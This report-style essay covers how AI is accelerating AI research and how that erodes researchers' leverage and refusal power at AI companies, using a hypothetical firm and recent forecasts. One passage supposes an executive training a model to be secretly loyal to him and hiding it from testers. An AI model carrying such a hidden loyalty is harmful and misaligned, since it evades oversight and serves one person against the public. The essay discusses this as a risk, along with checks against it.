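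*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop, includes the view that AI's role in research is "a mundane extension of existing software tools". That view was still reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

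A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
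3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's rough figure.

A tenfold speed-up could still depend on people taking part in all of the research. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. In that case, the company loses ten times as much research as before with each researcher who leaves. If AI were instead doing nine-tenths of the research by itself, losing the same person would hardly matter. The speed-up figure alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

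### If nine-tenths of the researchers leave

Suppose 90 of Larkfield's 100 equally productive researchers leave, and the company keeps its models and computers but hires no replacements. If people do a share *h* of the research work and AI does the rest without human help, then 0.1*h* + (1 − *h*) of the work still gets done.

The pace of discovery would fall less than the amount of work, because Larkfield could still run experiments on its computers. If labour and computing matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the pace is proportional to the square root of the remaining work.

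| | Research work left | Pace of discovery left |
|---|---|---|
| People did 80% of the work, and AI continues alone | 28% | 53% |
| People did 20% of the work, and AI continues alone | 82% | 91% |
| AI needs a person for every project, whatever share people did | 10% | 32% |

In the last row, all other work has to wait for the tasks that humans do. If every researcher was already fully occupied with those tasks, the ten who stay can keep only a tenth of the projects going, even though AI was doing most of the work.

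But the ten might have time for more projects. If choosing experiments and correcting the AI's mistakes took only a fifth of each researcher's week, and AI could take over the rest of the job, ten people working full-time on those two tasks could steer half of Larkfield's projects.

DeepMind's figures allow a similar calculation for code. If nine-tenths of its engineers left and the rest each helped with no more changes than they do now, the company could complete the 12% of changes that need little human input and a tenth of the other 88%, or about 21% of its present output. The true figure could be higher if the remaining engineers gave each change less attention, or lower if those who left had been directing the hardest work.

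Larkfield's position also depends on its rivals. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ten who stay can do as much as all 100 could have done without AI. A company that lost nearly everyone in 2023 could not have used AI to make up for the loss in this way. But Larkfield's rivals would have the same AI and all their researchers, and perhaps Larkfield's ninety as well. A board might accept that if it only wanted to finish six months of safety tests, but it could not if it wanted Larkfield to stay among the leading companies.

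### Is staff leverage running out?

DeepMind's union organisers expect automation to weaken staff. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal for resignation agreements made a similar point, writing that if recursive self-improvement could be nine months away, researchers have less and less time before they lose their power.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

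This definition is close to a test of whether a company needs its key staff, but it compares AI alone with people alone. A company past that point might still do far better with both. Its directors could survive a walkout, but the company might fall far behind a rival whose researchers had stayed.

The date could easily move again. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave only even odds of reaching this point before 2029. The group's own model had given a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. METR's report did most to change their minds, so the forecast is subject to that report's uncertainty. Other methods they tried gave dates as late as mid-2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and also projects that its model, Claude, will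 be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast is not independent support, because both forecasts rely on what has happened at Anthropic.

Companies have a commercial reason to automate their researchers' work even if they are not in dispute with their staff. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

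Steinhorn reports, however, that DeepMind has made no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. The technology also changes so fast that a model may be out of date before a new employee has learned to work on it. These accounts come from people who support the union, but a company that thought it could soon do without its researchers would have less reason to worry about losing them.

If employees do lose their leverage, boards will benefit. In an earlier version of the Larkfield case, the safety tests required forty researchers, and only twenty were likely to stay. If AI doubled what each researcher could do, the board could refuse the engineers' demand and the remaining twenty could still finish the tests. A charter that protects the directors would then protect their decisions too, provided the company kept control of its models and computers.

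### Or concentrating in fewer people?

AI might instead take over routine research first and leave a few people to choose what to work on. If ten people direct research that once took 100, each of them directs a tenth of it. Ten people could also agree to leave together more easily than 100 could.

When one researcher leaves an AI company, colleagues can follow, and a direct competitor will hire them. Google had moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, to a team working on AI for coding. Within months he left for Anthropic, and his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel went too, according to the newsletter Turing Post. They made no publicly known demands of Google first, so this was turnover rather than a threat.

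A small group is also cheaper to keep. With retention bonuses of $15 million each, the figure Turner imagined, keeping ten people would cost $150 million, which a leading AI company could pay without much trouble, while keeping a thousand would cost $15 billion. With a small group, managers would also know whom to satisfy, and could fill those jobs with people who already agreed with them.

The few employees a company still depends on would also give up more by leaving. Anthropic's researchers get much of their speed from internal models that the public cannot use. Someone who works ten times faster with such a model will lose part of that advantage at a company with a weaker one, and most of it at a start-up. Their threat to leave would therefore be convincing only if they could move to one of a handful of rivals.

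As AI takes over more work, employees' leverage could first concentrate in the people who choose research directions, then disappear. While the company still needs people to make those choices, each task AI takes over makes them more valuable. Once AI can choose directions as well as they do, they are no longer hard to replace. Most other employees lose their leverage in the first stage, because the company can already manage without them. A safety pledge that depends on hundreds of signatures would therefore stop being effective sooner than a threat from the heads of research.

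### Staff who can refuse

If staff no longer did the work, they would lose both their leverage over company policy and their ability to refuse to take part in something plainly wrong. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove a check on leaders who try to seize power illegally. Such leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people may refuse or expose the plan. If AI can do the work, the leaders no longer need them. The leaders they consider include heads of state, military officials and executives of AI companies.

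Suppose a chief executive wanted to train a model to be secretly loyal to him, so that it would serve him even after governments and other companies had come to depend on it. Today he would need engineers to prepare the training data, run the training and hide the result from colleagues who test the model, and any of those engineers could refuse. If AI did those jobs, he might need only access to the system and one or two accomplices.

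A smaller staff makes it less likely that anyone will expose the plan. Suppose each employee who could discover it has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 100 such employees, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten, it is about 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues influence one another. An executive who chooses which ten stay can also pick those least likely to object, which would lower the second figure.

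Companies can train AI to refuse too, as the Forethought report recommends. A model that refused reliably could be a better check than people, some of whom will go along with almost anything. But thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so someone who could retrain it to comply would remove every copy's refusal at once, whereas a leader has to win over human staff one by one. The report therefore also recommends that outsiders check AI for hidden loyalties and that more than one group have access to the most powerful systems.

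AI companies' staff also may not be much of a check now. Google went ahead with its Pentagon contract in 2026 despite the petition, and very few people resigned. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. If he had been planning something seriously wrong, their loyalty would have helped him. But neither episode involved anything as flagrant as a coup, and many employees who would put up with a contract they dislike would refuse to help overthrow a government.

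DeepMind's organisers want a right of refusal, but it would be worth much less if a manager could immediately give the refused task to an AI system. Staff could still warn the public. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else.

Outside auditors could do part of this job when fewer employees are left to do it, but they would need the right to publish what they find. METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report, and whether the report's findings depended on that evidence, but could not reveal the evidence itself.
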